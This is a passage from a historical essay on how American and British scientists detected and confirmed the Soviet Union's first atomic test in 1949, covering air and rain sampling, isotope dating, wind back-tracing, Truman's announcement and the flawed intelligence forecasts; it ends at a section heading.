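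It did so that weekend. The station reported each measurement to Washington, where the staff plotted it, and the points increasingly suggested fresh fission products. The staff still hesitated to think of a bomb. A classified chart from Friday's intelligence briefing, which somebody had left in the data centre, gave 1953 as the most likely year for the first Soviet test.

They also needed to know whether Johnson's aircraft had flown through the front or the back of a cloud. If it was the back, most of the debris had already gone east. AFOAT-1 scheduled a flight from Alaska to Hawaii on Sunday and another from California to Alaska on Monday, and later sent an aircraft to search over the Beaufort Sea, north of Alaska. On Monday, before the special flights had settled the question, an aircraft from Guam that had flown over the North Pacific at only 10,000 feet brought in a far stronger sample.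 Its filter paper measured 1,000 counts per minute, twenty times the threshold. The flights to Hawaii and from California also found debris. From then on, AFOAT-1 concentrated on collecting as much debris as possible.

Tracerlab telephoned before dawn on Wednesday 7 September with its first chemical findings, which pointed to fission. The next day William Webster, who handled atomic energy matters for the Secretary of Defense, told the Atomic Energy Commission that the network might have found a Soviet explosion. The investigation got its own code name, Vermont.

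The CIA was more cautious on Friday. Its *Report of Surveilance* (1949) describes the air samples of 3 to 7 September as far more radioactive than normal. It lists an atomic explosion in Asia as the first possible cause, followed by volcanic activity and radioactive gas from Hanford, the American plutonium plant in Washington State. (The memorandum dates the last comparable readings to American tests in August 1948, but those tests took place in April and May.) *How the U.S. Found Out About Russia's First Nuclear Test* (Lynch, 2019) concludes from this that American intelligence knew something strange had happened but could not say what. This fairly describes the CIA's position, but AFOAT-1 had gone further because it already had two days of chemical results from Tracerlab.

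In the following week the budget dispute nearly stopped the work. On 12 September the consultants appointed in the spring recommended cutting the research side of the programme and reducing its budget for the year to less than the Air Force had already committed. Higher officials approved, and by 16 September the Research and Development Board had issued an order to halt further spending. Laboratories on both coasts were then analysing the Soviet debris. The consultants presumably did not know this, because AFOAT-1 shared information with very few people. Karl Compton, the physicist who chaired the board, reversed the order once he understood what the programme was working on. After the detection became public, Burr writes, the Air Force got the money for the comprehensive network it had wanted.

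Between 3 and 16 September, the Air Force flew 92 special missions, or six to seven a day, in addition to the three or so routine ones. They covered an area from Guam to the North Pole and from California to the British Isles. Northrup and Rock count more than 500 radioactive samples, 167 of them above 1,000 counts per minute. Gordin gives the same totals, but he may have taken them from Northrup's own accounts, so they may not be an independent check. Even if the totals are somewhat wrong, a faulty counter or a single contaminated aircraft could not explain so many radioactive samples.

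### The Navy's rainwater

While the Air Force sampled air, the Navy collected rain in a separate programme called Project Rainbarrel. Its chemists needed a way to extract tiny amounts of radioactive dust from large volumes of water, and they found it at a Washington waterworks. Workers there added a fifth of a gram of aluminium sulphate to each gallon, which formed soft flakes that sank and carried the silt down with them. The chemists expected radioactive particles to sink in the same way.

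In June 1948 Luther Lockhart tried the method in the Virgin Islands, where people stored rainwater in concrete cisterns. He treated 2,500 gallons (about 9,500 litres) and brought back five gallons of sludge. The laboratory found that the sludge contained fission products in proportions that matched that spring's American tests. The Navy immediately classified the report as Top Secret, and for a time Lockhart and his co-author, Irving Blifford, could not read it because they lacked the clearance.

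The next trip was less informative than the Navy scientists later made it sound. A young chemist, Jack Kane, sampled pond water on Shemya, at the end of the Aleutian chain, and on Kodiak, off southern Alaska. He found no fission products, and Friedman and colleagues take this as proof that the Soviets had not exploded a bomb in the air for several years. But the ponds held no detectable trace of the recent American tests either, so a distant Soviet explosion could also have gone undetected.

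In Washington, the laboratory's cleaners scrubbed a roof for the chemists, but the next rain still ran off it full of fission products, which the roof had absorbed from the fallout of earlier American tests. The Navy therefore bought new corrugated aluminium roofs, each with an area of a thousand square feet (93 square metres), and set them up in Washington and on Kodiak with clean gutters and a tank. The operators had orders to treat the water whenever a nearby air filter gave an unusual reading. In dry weather they could wash the roof to collect settled dust.

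The stations were ready by April 1949, and the samples from Kodiak showed no fission products until September. The gamma-ray detector on Kodiak gave strong signals during rain between 6 and 12 September and again between the 13th and the 17th. The air monitor in Washington responded on the 10th, and the laboratory collected the next rain there on the 13th. Special flights brought the sludge from Kodiak to Washington, where some samples gave tens of thousands of counts per minute. The Air Force sent over one of its own filter papers, which gave only a few counts, and the Navy did not think it was worth having a chemist analyze it.

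The rain was so much more radioactive partly because it can collect debris from far more air than an aircraft's filter can. A filter on a B-29 sampled about 2,300 cubic metres of air in three hours. A layer of debris three kilometres thick above a roof of this size has a volume of about 280,000 cubic metres. If rain washes all the debris out of that layer, the tank receives debris from some 120 times as much air as the filter sampled.

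Critics in the Air Force had objected that rain might not fall on a station when a cloud passed over. Rain did fall on a station in 1949, and Friedman and colleagues say that it never failed them in later years. In September 1948 they had closed all the gamma-ray detectors outside naval stations, and they now think that most of the American ones would have picked up Joe-1. The aircraft found the debris three days before rain collection gave its earliest signal on Kodiak, and they could track it, which two fixed stations could not.

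### The British flights and the Hanford readings

By about 8 September, debris had crossed North America and was over the Atlantic, on its way to Britain. With President Truman's approval, American officials decided to warn the British. On 10 September they took Alex Longair, a scientific attaché at the British Embassy in Washington, to a telex room and told him what they had found. A teletype conference with London followed.

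Britain had its own sampling flights, but Burr notes that the next one was not due until 14 September. In four days the air could have moved some 4,000 kilometres, and the British might have missed important evidence, so they sent up extra aircraft on two routes, called Bismuth and Nocturnal, and collected the debris. For flights of similar length and height, their best sample was about twenty times as radioactive as any they had obtained from the American tests of 1948. The American debris had come from a tropical atoll on the other side of the world and had probably thinned out much more before it reached British aircraft, so the difference does not mean that the Soviet bomb was twenty times as powerful.

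The British result was only partly independent. British crews collected the material and British scientists measured it, so an error in the American instruments could not have produced the British result. But the Americans had told the British when and where to look.

A report from Hanford is harder to assess. Moul (2025) writes in *The "Green Run"* that Jack Healy, of the plant's radiation safety division, was checking air filters on nearby Rattlesnake Mountain in early September when he found unusual radioactivity. It decayed quickly, so he suspected a recent nuclear test, and the Air Force sent specialists to look at his samples. The timing fits the passage of the cloud over the western United States. However, the filters were there to monitor Hanford's own releases, which were large, and decay measurements alone would not easily distinguish those from bomb debris. Moul also writes that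 the Air Force had not yet had a chance to prove it could detect a test this way, but it had done so in 1948. Healy may well have caught debris from Joe-1, but the case for a Soviet explosion did not depend on his samples.

### Tracing the air backwards

Debris over the Pacific showed that something had exploded, and meteorologists had to work out where. AFOAT-1 had given this task to the Weather Bureau, partly because the government's budget office did not want agencies to set up their own weather services. Harry Wexler, the bureau's director of research, created a unit with the deliberately meaningless name Special Projects Section and put Machta in charge. Secrecy kept the unit tiny, and most of its other members were former students from Chicago whom Wexler knew.

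Their method was to calculate a back-trajectory, the path of an air mass reconstructed backwards in time from wind records. An analyst starts from the place, height and time at which an aircraft collected debris. From the weather map he reads the wind there and moves the air back along it, for example by six hours:

earlier position = later position − wind velocity × time

He then takes the map for that earlier time, reads the wind at the new position and repeats the step. After enough steps he has a line running west across Asia. The debris could have entered the air anywhere along that line, so he needs the date of the explosion to know where to stop. The chemists supply that date in this case.

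The wind data were poor. The Air Force intercepted weather reports that the Soviets broadcast openly, but these contained transmission errors, and Machta's group had to check them carefully. Intercepted reports can also be deliberately false, according to an Air & Space Forces Magazine article on weather intelligence. Gordin writes that the analysts had no reliable wind measurements for the first few days of the debris's journey. For large parts of the path, they calculated the wind from maps of air pressure.

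Air starts to flow from high pressure towards low, but the earth's rotation turns it aside. When the two effects balance, the wind blows along the lines of equal pressure. Meteorologists call this theoretical wind geostrophic, and its speed is

v = G / (2 × ρ × Ω × sin φ)

where G is the change in pressure per metre across those lines, ρ the density of the air, Ω the rate of the earth's rotation (7.29 × 10⁻⁵ radians per second) and φ the latitude. Suppose that the pressure changes by 3 millibars over 300 kilometres, at latitude 50° and a height of five kilometres, where a cubic metre of air weighs 0.74 kilograms. The formula gives about 12 metres per second, or a thousand kilometres a day.

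Real winds are not perfectly balanced, and Gordin puts the possible error of this substitute at 25 per cent in either direction. A constant error of that size over a journey of 5,000 kilometres would put the estimated starting point off by 1,250 kilometres. Machta knew this weakness well because he had just written his doctoral thesis on unbalanced winds. He had found that forecasters tended to draw the pressure lines too close to west-east.

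The unit produced maps of the Soviet Union, coloured in crayon to show how likely each region was to be the test site. The possible area stretched from 35° to 170° east, which is nearly 10,000 kilometres at latitude 50°. The analysts settled on 27 August as the most probable date, two days before the actual test. According to Burr, they rated the area around Semipalatinsk as less likely than others.

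Machta blamed the wrong date for the poor result. If debris travels a thousand kilometres a day, two extra days move the apparent origin about 2,000 kilometres further west, from eastern Kazakhstan almost to the Volga. Many years later he repeated the work with the true date and found the estimate would have been quite good. He thought the error was unavoidable because nobody in 1949 knew enough about how fission produces the isotopes Tracerlab used for dating. But Tracerlab's people later said they had known the right date, although AFOAT-1 had told Machta that nobody did. He was still trying to resolve this contradiction in 1993.

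A more favourable figure comes from Machta's old unit, now the Air Resources Laboratory of the US weather and ocean agency. Chai, Cohen and colleagues (2024) state in *HYSPLIT Nuclear Applications and Emergence Response* that the estimated site was off by only about 5 per cent of the path's length, compared with a typical 20 per cent. That would be 250 kilometres on a path of 5,000 kilometres. They cite a 1992 article by Machta, and the figure probably describes his later calculation, which used the correct date. It does not fit what he and Burr say about the 1949 estimate.

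### Why the seismographs did not find it

The bomb exploded on a tower above the ground on 29 August, and a weather aircraft collected radioactive dust on 3 September. Some popular accounts wrongly credit seismic instruments with the discovery. HISTORY.com's *President Truman announces Soviets have exploded a nuclear device* (2009), for example, says that American scientists recorded seismic activity on 3 September that unmistakably came from an underground nuclear test.

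After the filters triggered the alert, AFOAT-1 looked for other signals. Northrup and Rock report that the Coast and Geodetic Survey's seismic stations showed no shock from the Soviet Union. The Army's acoustic records also seemed to show nothing at first. The seismic failure was unsurprising, because the seismographs had shown only a short range in the 1948 trial. The mistake in the popular version may come from later history. After the 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, the United States and the Soviet Union moved theirs underground, where seismographs became the main means of detection.

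## From a radioactive filter to proof of a bomb

With no help from the seismographs or the acoustic stations, the Americans had to work out from dust what had happened. On 9 September Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the director of the CIA, gave President Truman four possible explanations, and he allowed for a combination of them:

- An atomic explosion in Asia.
- Volcanic activity in Asia or in the islands north of Japan.
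- Radioactive gases from Hanford, which low easterly winds had carried out over the Pacific and higher westerly winds had brought back.
- Waste from a Soviet bomb plant, or an explosion there.

A volcano was a plausible source because one had erupted in the northern Japanese islands on 2 September, the day before Lieutenant Johnson's flight. Hillenkoetter thought that its radioactive material could very well have entered the air there. Tracerlab's chemical analysis was already evidence against this explanation. Gordin writes that in its calls of 7 September, the laboratory reported barium, cerium and molybdenum in the samples.

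These elements were present in amounts far too small to see or weigh. Radiochemists handle such traces by dissolving the sample and adding a few milligrams of the ordinary, stable element. Radioactive barium behaves chemically like any other barium, so when the chemist makes the added barium settle out as a solid, the radioactive atoms come with it. The chemist weighs the solid to find how much barium was lost along the way, corrects the radioactivity count for the loss, and then does the same for cerium, molybdenum and other elements. According to the U.S. Air Force, Tracerlab generally used only half of each filter paper for this in the 1948 trial and kept the other half in case of further questions.

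A volcano throws out uranium, thorium and their decay products, but practically no barium-140 or molybdenum-99. Those two isotopes have half-lives of 12.75 and 2.75 days, so any that the young earth contained decayed billions of years ago. Uranium produces a little of both when it splits without being hit by a neutron, but this happens so rarely that matching the barium-140 from Joe-1 would take more uranium than the whole earth contains.

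Hanford did produce fission products, but the ones that could escape would not explain what was on the filter. When the plant's workers dissolved spent reactor fuel in acid to extract plutonium, the gases and vapours released were mainly xenon and iodine, while barium, cerium and molybdenum mostly stayed in the acid. Hanford also normally let its fuel stand for weeks or months before dissolving it, and after 90 days less than a billionth of the molybdenum-99 remains.

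An accident at a Soviet plant was much harder to rule out. A burning or exploding reactor could throw solid fission products into the air over Asia, and a chemist would find many of the same elements on the filter as after a bomb test. To tell the two apart, the chemist would need to know whether the atoms had all formed at the same moment.

### Dating the fission

The amount of one isotope on a filter is little help in dating the debris, because nobody knows how much was there to begin with. The ratio between two isotopes avoids this problem. If an aircraft catches half as much debris, it catches half as much of both isotopes, so the ratio stays the same.

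Suppose that an explosion produces two isotopes, and that the first decays faster. Each has a decay constant λ, the fraction of its atoms that decay per day, which equals 0.693 divided by its half-life in days. If R₀ is the ratio of their activities at the explosion, the ratio after t days is

R = R₀ × e^(−(λ₁ − λ₂)t)

Solving for t gives the age:

t = ln(R₀/R) / (λ₁ − λ₂)

The chemist measures R and calculates R₀. To get R₀, he multiplies the share of fissions that produce each isotope by that isotope's decay constant, then divides the result for molybdenum-99 by the result for barium-140. About 6.1 per cent of plutonium fissions produce molybdenum-99, which has a decay constant of 0.252 per day, and 5.3 per cent produce barium-140, which has a decay constant of 0.054 per day. R₀ is therefore about 5.3.

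If a chemist then measures a ratio of 0.89, the debris is

ln(5.3/0.89) / 0.198 ≈ 9.0 days old

He should get this result on 7 September from an explosion on 29 August. A ratio 10 per cent too high, at 0.98, would give 8.5 days, which moves the date by only half a day.

Cerium-141 and cerium-144 give a much less precise date. Their decay constants are 0.0213 and 0.0024 per day, and R₀ is about 12.3. A measured ratio of 10.4 gives

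ln(12.3/10.4) / 0.0189 ≈ 8.9 days

A 10 per cent error now turns 10.4 into 11.4 and lowers the age to 4.0 days, moving the date by about five days. In general, the same relative error shifts the date by ln(1.1) / (λ₁ − λ₂), so pairing a fast-decaying isotope with a slower one keeps the shift small.

Molybdenum decays so quickly that only half a per cent of it is left three weeks after an explosion, and a weak sample may then contain too little to count accurately. Cerium remains useful for months. Another advantage of cerium is that the chemist loses the same share of both isotopes during the separation, because they are the same element.

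An error in the starting ratio, R₀, affects the result as much as an error in the measurement, and chemists in 1949 knew the starting ratios less well than chemists do now. These ratios depend on whether uranium or plutonium splits and on how fast the neutrons are moving. Elements also condense from the fireball at different temperatures, so a particle may not contain them in the proportions that fission produced.

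### Ruling out a reactor

Tracerlab called these dates "radioactive birthdays", according to Invention & Technology, and looked for isotopes that shared one. In a bomb, all the fission happens practically at once, so every pair of isotopes should give the same date. A reactor makes fission products continuously for months. The short-lived ones soon decay as fast as they form, so their amount stops growing, while the long-lived ones keep accumulating.

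If a reactor ran at constant power for 100 days and then blew up, a chemist who analysed the debris at once and assumed that it came from a bomb would calculate an age of 8 days from molybdenum and barium, but 40 days from the cerium isotopes. The two results would stay about a month apart however long he waited, and ordinary measuring error could not explain the gap.

A single formation date for the fission products rules out an accident in an established reactor, or a leak of old waste, more firmly than an accident in a reactor that has only just started. After ten days of running, a new reactor's molybdenum and barium would give an age of about 4 days and its cerium about 5, a difference well within the uncertainty. The quantity of debris is slight further evidence against a new reactor, because a 100-megawatt reactor needs more than ten days to produce as many fissions as Joe-1, and most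 of its contents would probably stay on the ground if it exploded.

Analysts could also tell the two apart by identifying which material had split. The early plutonium-producing reactors ran on natural uranium, in which most fissions occur in uranium-235. Plutonium fission yields roughly ten times as much ruthenium-106 as uranium-235 fission, and an even larger excess of silver-111. Northrup and Rock list silver and ruthenium among the elements analysts identified in the debris. If these elements were as abundant as in plutonium fission, a newly started uranium reactor could not have been the source.

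John Manley of Los Alamos, quoted in Invention & Technology, said that by 14 September 95 per cent of the experts working on the data believed a bomb had produced the samples. Lloyd Zumwalt, the head of Tracerlab's Berkeley laboratory, remembered sleeping no more than four hours a day during the two weeks of analysis.

### What the bomb was made of

The debris also contained neptunium-239. Natural uranium is more than 99 per cent uranium-238, which usually absorbs a slow neutron without splitting and becomes uranium-239. Uranium-239 decays within hours to neptunium-239, which has a half-life of 2.36 days and decays to plutonium-239. The neptunium on the filters meant that a good deal of uranium-238 had recently absorbed neutrons.

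To judge how much, Tracerlab had to know how many counts a given number of neptunium atoms would produce in its instruments. It had not yet made this calibration, so it urgently asked Los Alamos for help. Northrup and Rock write that Los Alamos irradiated material over the weekend of 10 September and delivered it on Monday. They had to hurry because less than 2 per cent of the neptunium from 29 August was left by then. With the calibration, Tracerlab could conclude that the Soviet device had contained normal uranium.

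Neptunium could not distinguish a bomb from a reactor, because reactors fuelled with natural uranium also produce it continuously. But once other evidence pointed to a bomb, the neptunium was a clue to its design. A bomb's core can sit inside a heavy shell, called a tamper, which reflects escaping neutrons back and holds the core together slightly longer. The bomb used in the first American test, at Alamogordo in New Mexico, and the one dropped on Nagasaki both had a plutonium core and a natural uranium tamper. Burr writes that AFOAT-1 had concluded before Truman's announcement that the Soviet bomb did too.

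From the plutonium, the Americans could infer that the bomb used implosion, in which explosives squeeze the core from all sides. The simpler gun design, which fires one piece of material into another, brings plutonium together too slowly, so stray neutrons start the chain reaction before the pieces meet. The Soviet device was a virtual copy of the Nagasaki bomb, as Invention & Technology says, but the debris could hardly have proved it. Chemical analysis identifies the materials and how much of them reacted, and two bombs made of the same materials can differ in size and construction.

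The accounts also disagree about how well the bomb's yield could be estimated. Invention & Technology says that the amount of debris, together with the weather, gave a decent estimate of about 20 kilotons. Northrup and Rock write that without seismic or acoustic signals, nobody could estimate the yield precisely in September. Their version is more convincing because the analysts did not know how much debris had fallen to the ground near the test site or how large the cloud had become.

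There is a way round that problem, but it needs an assumption. A chemist can compare the number of plutonium atoms that split, f, with the number left over, p, in the same sample. The fraction that split is

f / (f + p)

and it does not depend on how much of the cloud he has caught. If a fifth of the plutonium had split, and if the core weighed 6.2 kilograms like the one used at Nagasaki, the yield would be about 22 kilotons. With a core half as heavy it would be 11. The debris gives the fraction, but the weight of the core has to come from elsewhere. (The calculation also ignores any fission in the tamper.)

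### When the explosion happened

The laboratories and offices gave different dates, some of them only after the public announcement:

| Source of the date | Date of the explosion | When reported |
|---|---|---|
| Tracerlab | 29 August, midnight Greenwich time | By 20 September |
| AFOAT-1 | 27 to 30 August | 19 September |
| Naval Research Laboratory | Probably not before 24 August | 22 September |
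| General Vandenberg | 26 to 29 August | 22 September |
| Weather Bureau | 27 to 29 August | 29 September |
| Los Alamos | Probably no more than a month earlier | 4 October |

Most of these dates come from Burr. Tracerlab's comes from Invention & Technology, which points out that it was only one hour off the true time. That must have been partly luck, because even with molybdenum and barium, one-hour accuracy requires an error of less than 1 per cent in the ratio, and the chemists did not know the starting ratio that well. Midnight may also have just meant the beginning of the 29th. Still, the date was right, and the method was precise enough to determine it.

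The Navy's chemists probably had the harder task, because they had collected most of their material from rain in the second week of September or later, when little molybdenum remained. In 1948 they had compared cerium isotopes to match Virgin Islands rainwater to the American tests. If they used this method again, a limit of 24 August is about what one would expect, since it is five days before the explosion and a 10 per cent error in the cerium ratio shifts the date by five days. Friedman and colleagues, who quote the Navy's report, do not present the limit as an estimate of the most likely day.

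The analysts' choice of 27 August was two days off. An error of that size needs a mistake of only 4 per cent in the cerium ratio, but nearly 50 per cent in the molybdenum-to-barium ratio. The wrong date could easily have come from the longer-lived isotopes, or from an attempt to reconcile the chemistry with uncertain winds, but it is unlikely to have come from a good measurement of fresh molybdenum. This makes it more believable that Tracerlab had the right date in September, as its people later told Machta, although it does not explain why AFOAT-1 failed to pass the date on.

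The disagreement hardly mattered for Truman's purpose. All the dates were consistent with an explosion in the last week of August, and none indicated several months of fission in a reactor. The laboratories were not completely independent, since Los Alamos had helped improve Tracerlab's methods and any mistake in the fission data would have affected both. But the Navy had collected its own debris from rain, and its chemists had developed their own procedure.

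### The Bush panel

The Air Force still wanted outside experts to check the evidence, so it asked Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the war, to lead a small panel. Oppenheimer was a member, although less than two years earlier he had dismissed the idea of collecting debris from distant tests as nonsense. Henriques and Zumwalt presented Tracerlab's results, and the panel also heard from Los Alamos, the Navy and the British.

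The panel gave its opinion in a letter to Vandenberg on 20 September. According to Northrup and Rock's summary, the chemists had identified neptunium-239 and a series of fission products, whose ratios gave a date for the fission. Air movements placed the source somewhere in Asia, within the wide range of longitudes that the Weather Bureau had marked out. The panel found this evidence consistent with a bomb whose nuclear composition resembled that of the Alamogordo bomb.

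It then considered other proposed explanations and found none of them technically likely. One unlikely alternative was consistent with the chemistry, but it involved enough plutonium to make an atomic bomb. Even if some strange accident had occurred, the Soviet Union would have had enough of the most difficult ingredient of a bomb. This was a strong argument because the US government mainly wanted to know whether its monopoly had ended.

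Vandenberg passed the conclusion to Louis Johnson, the Secretary of Defense, on 22 September. Burr quotes him: "I believe an atomic bomb has been detonated over the Asiatic land mass". The wording is cautious about place, as the analysts could not name a test site. The attribution to the Soviet Union rested partly on the fact that no other state in that part of the world could have built a bomb.

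Northrup and Rock report that even at a meeting on 23 September about the announcement, somebody recommended delaying it a few days for a more complete chemical analysis. They do not say that this person doubted there had been a bomb. More time might have improved the estimated date or the account of the bomb's composition, which the government did not intend to publish anyway.

### Truman's announcement

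George Elsey, one of Truman's aides, took notes on conversations with him on the day of the announcement. The notes survive with the White House's *Statement by the President* (1949). According to them, Johnson and other officials had told Truman about ten days earlier that scientists were sure there had been an atomic explosion. The military wanted to release the news immediately.

Lynch dates the confirmation to 21 September, and Invention & Technology dates Truman's briefing to the 20th. Both dates probably refer to the formal conclusion after the Bush panel, while Elsey recorded the earlier warning. If so, the President waited about a week while his experts checked the case, and then a few more days.

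Elsey noted two reasons for the delay. Britain was about to devalue the pound, which it did on 18 September, and Truman thought that two shocks at once would be too much. Truman also "wanted to be sure", though Elsey's notes do not show whether he distrusted the science or merely wanted the review finished. The Atomic Energy Commission asked to inform the congressional committee that supervised it, but Truman refused, saying this was a military matter.

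Diplomats had doubts about announcing the explosion. Carlton Savage of the State Department recorded the preparations in a memorandum of 29 September. He and several colleagues learned of the explosion on the afternoon of the 19th and started writing answers to questions the public might ask. On the 21st they heard that the President was not ready to announce it. Charles Ross, at the White House, told Savage that Secretary of State Dean Acheson and the British foreign minister, Ernest Bevin, advised against an announcement for the time being. Ross himself feared that announcing it would dramatise the situation when Americans already had enough bad news, with strikes threatening.

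Truman told Senator Brian McMahon, the chairman of the congressional committee, on Thursday 22 September. At nine the next morning Savage's group learned that the announcement would come at eleven. The Cabinet, most of whom had known nothing, agreed to release it immediately.

In Northrup and Rock's more dramatic account, officials meeting on the 23rd were still discussing the proposed delay when Stephen Early, a Defense Department official who had been Franklin Roosevelt's press secretary, took a telephone call. He told the others that a rumour of the Soviet test had reached the news wires and would be public within an hour, so the announcement had to go out immediately. Northrup and Rock published this seventeen years later, whereas Savage wrote within a week. Early may well have received such a call, but Truman had apparently decided before it came.

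History News Network's *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test* gives another motive, that the White House wanted to pre-empt Soviet boasting. Neither Elsey nor Savage mentions this motive. American officials could reasonably have feared such boasting, although the Soviet leaders preferred to keep quiet.

Truman (1949) revealed very little in *Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test*. He said that an "atomic explosion" had occurred "within recent weeks", but he did not say on what date or where in the Soviet Union, mention plutonium, or call it a bomb. He spent most of the statement assuring readers that the government had always expected other countries to develop atomic energy, and he ended by calling for enforceable international control.

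The word "explosion" may reflect Truman's caution, but it also described what Vandenberg's service had been ordered to look for. Few readers thought of an accident. Britain and Canada made simultaneous announcements. *Russians Have Bomb*, a newspaper report from the next day, quotes the editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* as saying that any atomic explosion in Russia must have come from an atomic bomb.

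The Americans hoped to keep their detection methods secret, but Burr notes that the Soviets learned about them from spies at the British Embassy in Washington. The American public had to rely on journalists' guesses.

### What the analysts learned later

The evidence for plutonium became more direct after the announcement. Richard Baus and Luther Lockhart of the Naval Research Laboratory separated a little plutonium from the Kodiak rainwater. (Gordin writes that the Navy's report of 22 September had already suggested a plutonium bomb, but Northrup and Rock place the separation later.)

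Their sample gave about ten counts per minute of alpha particles, which are fast helium nuclei. If the counter registered half of the decays, the sample contained about 0.15 billionths of a gram of plutonium. That is nearly half a million times the mass of cerium-141 needed for the same count, because plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,000 years and hardly any of its atoms decay in a given minute. The Navy could attempt the analysis because the rain had concentrated so much debris.

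Friedman and colleagues describe how Maurice Shapiro, a cosmic-ray physicist at the same laboratory, checked the result. He recorded the alpha particles in a thick photographic emulsion, where each one left a microscopic track. Each isotope emits alpha particles with characteristic energies, and more energetic particles leave longer tracks. Those from plutonium-239 have about 5.2 million electronvolts, compared with 4.2 million for uranium-238. Shapiro found track lengths consistent with plutonium.

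This identified the element but did not show that it had exploded, since a damaged reactor or a plutonium factory could also release it. Los Alamos purified the sample, and a chemist at the University of California then examined its mixture of isotopes. Northrup and Rock report that the mixture indicated a nuclear explosion and not a reactor accident. This was the most specific evidence against the last rival explanation, and it arrived after the government had publicly committed itself to that conclusion.

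The plutonium finding stayed Top Secret for more than a dozen years, but it nearly became public on 28 October 1949, when Sumner Pike, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, casually mentioned it in a speech at a banquet for a conference on Geiger counters. Reporters and many scientists who knew nothing about the case were present, but none of them seems to have noticed.

In the second look at the Army's acoustic records, weak signals from two stations placed the explosion at Semipalatinsk at 1 a.m. Greenwich time (7 a.m. at the test site) and indicated a yield of about 20 kilotons, according to Northrup and Rock. Burr says the location was accurate to about 100 miles (160 kilometres) and the time to ten minutes.

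Such precision is plausible. A group of microphones can find the direction of a sound from the slightly different times it reaches each of them, and the directions from two stations cross at the source. At 5,000 kilometres, a two-degree error in direction moves the calculated source by about 175 kilometres. Sound takes four to five hours to travel that far, so a 3 per cent error in its assumed speed changes the calculated starting time by about eight minutes.

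The yield is less certain because the strength of a distant sound depends on the temperature and wind along its path as well as on the explosion. Still, the estimate agrees well with the 22 kilotons later reported in Russian accounts.

Gordin writes that until the mid-1950s the Americans believed the test had taken place on 27 August, so either the second reading of the acoustic records came years after the test or very few people learned of the better date it gave.

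## What intelligence had expected, and why it was wrong

By 23 September the American government knew that the Soviet Union had exploded a bomb, but nobody had told President Truman that one was coming. Intelligence about a rival's weapon can be an estimate of what the rival will be able to do and by when, a warning that a particular event is about to happen, or a detection, which is evidence that it has happened. For Joe-1 the Americans had a wrong estimate, no warning and a correct detection. A warning would have required news of preparations at the test site, such as the building of the tower, and no published account mentions any such news.

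### Three years of estimates

On 31 October 1946, the Office of Reports and Estimates, which wrote assessments for the whole government and soon became part of the CIA, made its first forecast of when the Soviet Union would produce an atomic bomb. Its analysts expected one between 1950 and 1953, according to *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005). They called any such forecast "at best educated guesswork".

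Later papers usually distinguished an earliest possible date from a most probable one. In *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*, Lowenhaupt, who worked as a scientist for the Army engineers running atomic intelligence after the war, traces this habit to them. Engineers first work out the shortest time a job can take, then estimate the likely delay.

| Date of the paper | Earliest possible date | Most probable date |
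|---|---|---|
| 31 October 1946 | 1950 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| 1 June 1947 | January 1950 | – |
| 15 December 1947 | 1951 | No date given, but doubtful before 1953 |
| 6 July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| 1 July 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| 20 September 1949 | – | Mid-1953 |

Steury observes that the forecasts became more precise but less accurate over time. The first had allowed for any date from 1950 to 1953.

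Some readers objected at the time. Northrup and Rock report that the Air Force's head of intelligence complained about the December 1947 paper, saying he could not understand why analysts would circulate an optimistic finding that was bound to give readers a false sense of security.

By July 1949, a committee from the State Department, the armed services, the Atomic Energy Commission and the CIA was writing the estimates. Gordon Arneson of the State Department claimed in a covering note that reliable intelligence now supported what had been educated guesses. The committee had proof that the Soviets were building up large-scale production of heavy water, which can slow the neutrons in a reactor. It estimated that if the Soviets used only heavy-water reactors to make plutonium, they could not have a bomb before mid-1951.

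The last paper in the table repeated the old date on the same day as the Bush panel's letter confirming a Soviet bomb. Burr attributes this to the analysts' lack of contact with scientific intelligence, but secrecy may explain it equally well. Hillenkoetter had sent Truman his memorandum on the radioactivity eleven days before his own analysts' paper appeared.

### Hillenkoetter's defence

On 17 October Hillenkoetter had to explain the error to the congressional committee on atomic energy. Burr quotes him as saying "I don't think we were taken by surprise", arguing that the estimate had been off by only a few months. Senator McMahon then read out the estimated date, mid-1953. Senator Eugene Millikin called it a "very bad mis-estimate". Representative Chester Holifield defended Hillenkoetter, saying that nobody could order intelligence from Russia the way people order groceries.

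Hillenkoetter was counting from the earliest possible date, mid-1950, which was ten months after Joe-1 and could loosely be called a few months. But in July 1949, two months before the test, the committee had thought the most probable date was mid-1953, which was 46 months too late.

Even the ten-month error is harder to excuse than it sounds, because the Soviets tested their bomb before what was supposed to be the earliest possible date. Hillenkoetter's (1948) memorandum to Truman, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, gave mid-1950 as the earliest date at which a Soviet bomb was "remotely possible". Arneson explains in his note that military planners used these estimates and wanted to be safe, so the committee assumed that the Soviets would solve their problems reasonably quickly.

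The CIA's analysts revised the September paper on 25 October. The revised *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR (Category No. 5)* (1949) contrasts the explosion with the earlier forecast of mid-1950 and leaves out mid-1953, as their director did.

### Counting from the first reactor

Analysts estimated the earliest possible date by comparing the Soviet project with the American one. In June 1947 they thought the Soviets had at best a small experimental reactor, like the one the Americans had first operated in December 1942. As a worst case, they assumed the Soviets would proceed from there as fast as the Americans had.

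The Americans took 957 days to get from their first reactor, on 2 December 1942, to their first bomb, on 16 July 1945. Lowenhaupt writes that in 1948 and 1949 the analysts believed the Soviet reactor had started in mid- to late 1947. Adding 957 days to 1 June 1947 gives 13 January 1950, which fits the analysts' limit of January 1950. Starting from the end of 1947 gives the middle of 1950.

Lowenhaupt later learned from a Soviet book that the reactor had started on 25 December 1946. The Soviets took 978 days from then to Joe-1, only three weeks longer than the Americans had taken. If the analysts had known the right starting date, their method would have predicted a test on 8 August 1949.

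Steury argues that American experience was not a valid timetable for the Soviet project. It was a very good one for this part of the work, although luck must have helped. The Soviets had worse ore and a country damaged by war, but they also had stolen designs and knew that a bomb would work, and these differences happened to cancel out.

The wrong starting date therefore accounts for nearly all of the ten-month error, but not for the mid-1953 estimate, which the analysts reached by adding three years of expected delay.

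### The uranium argument

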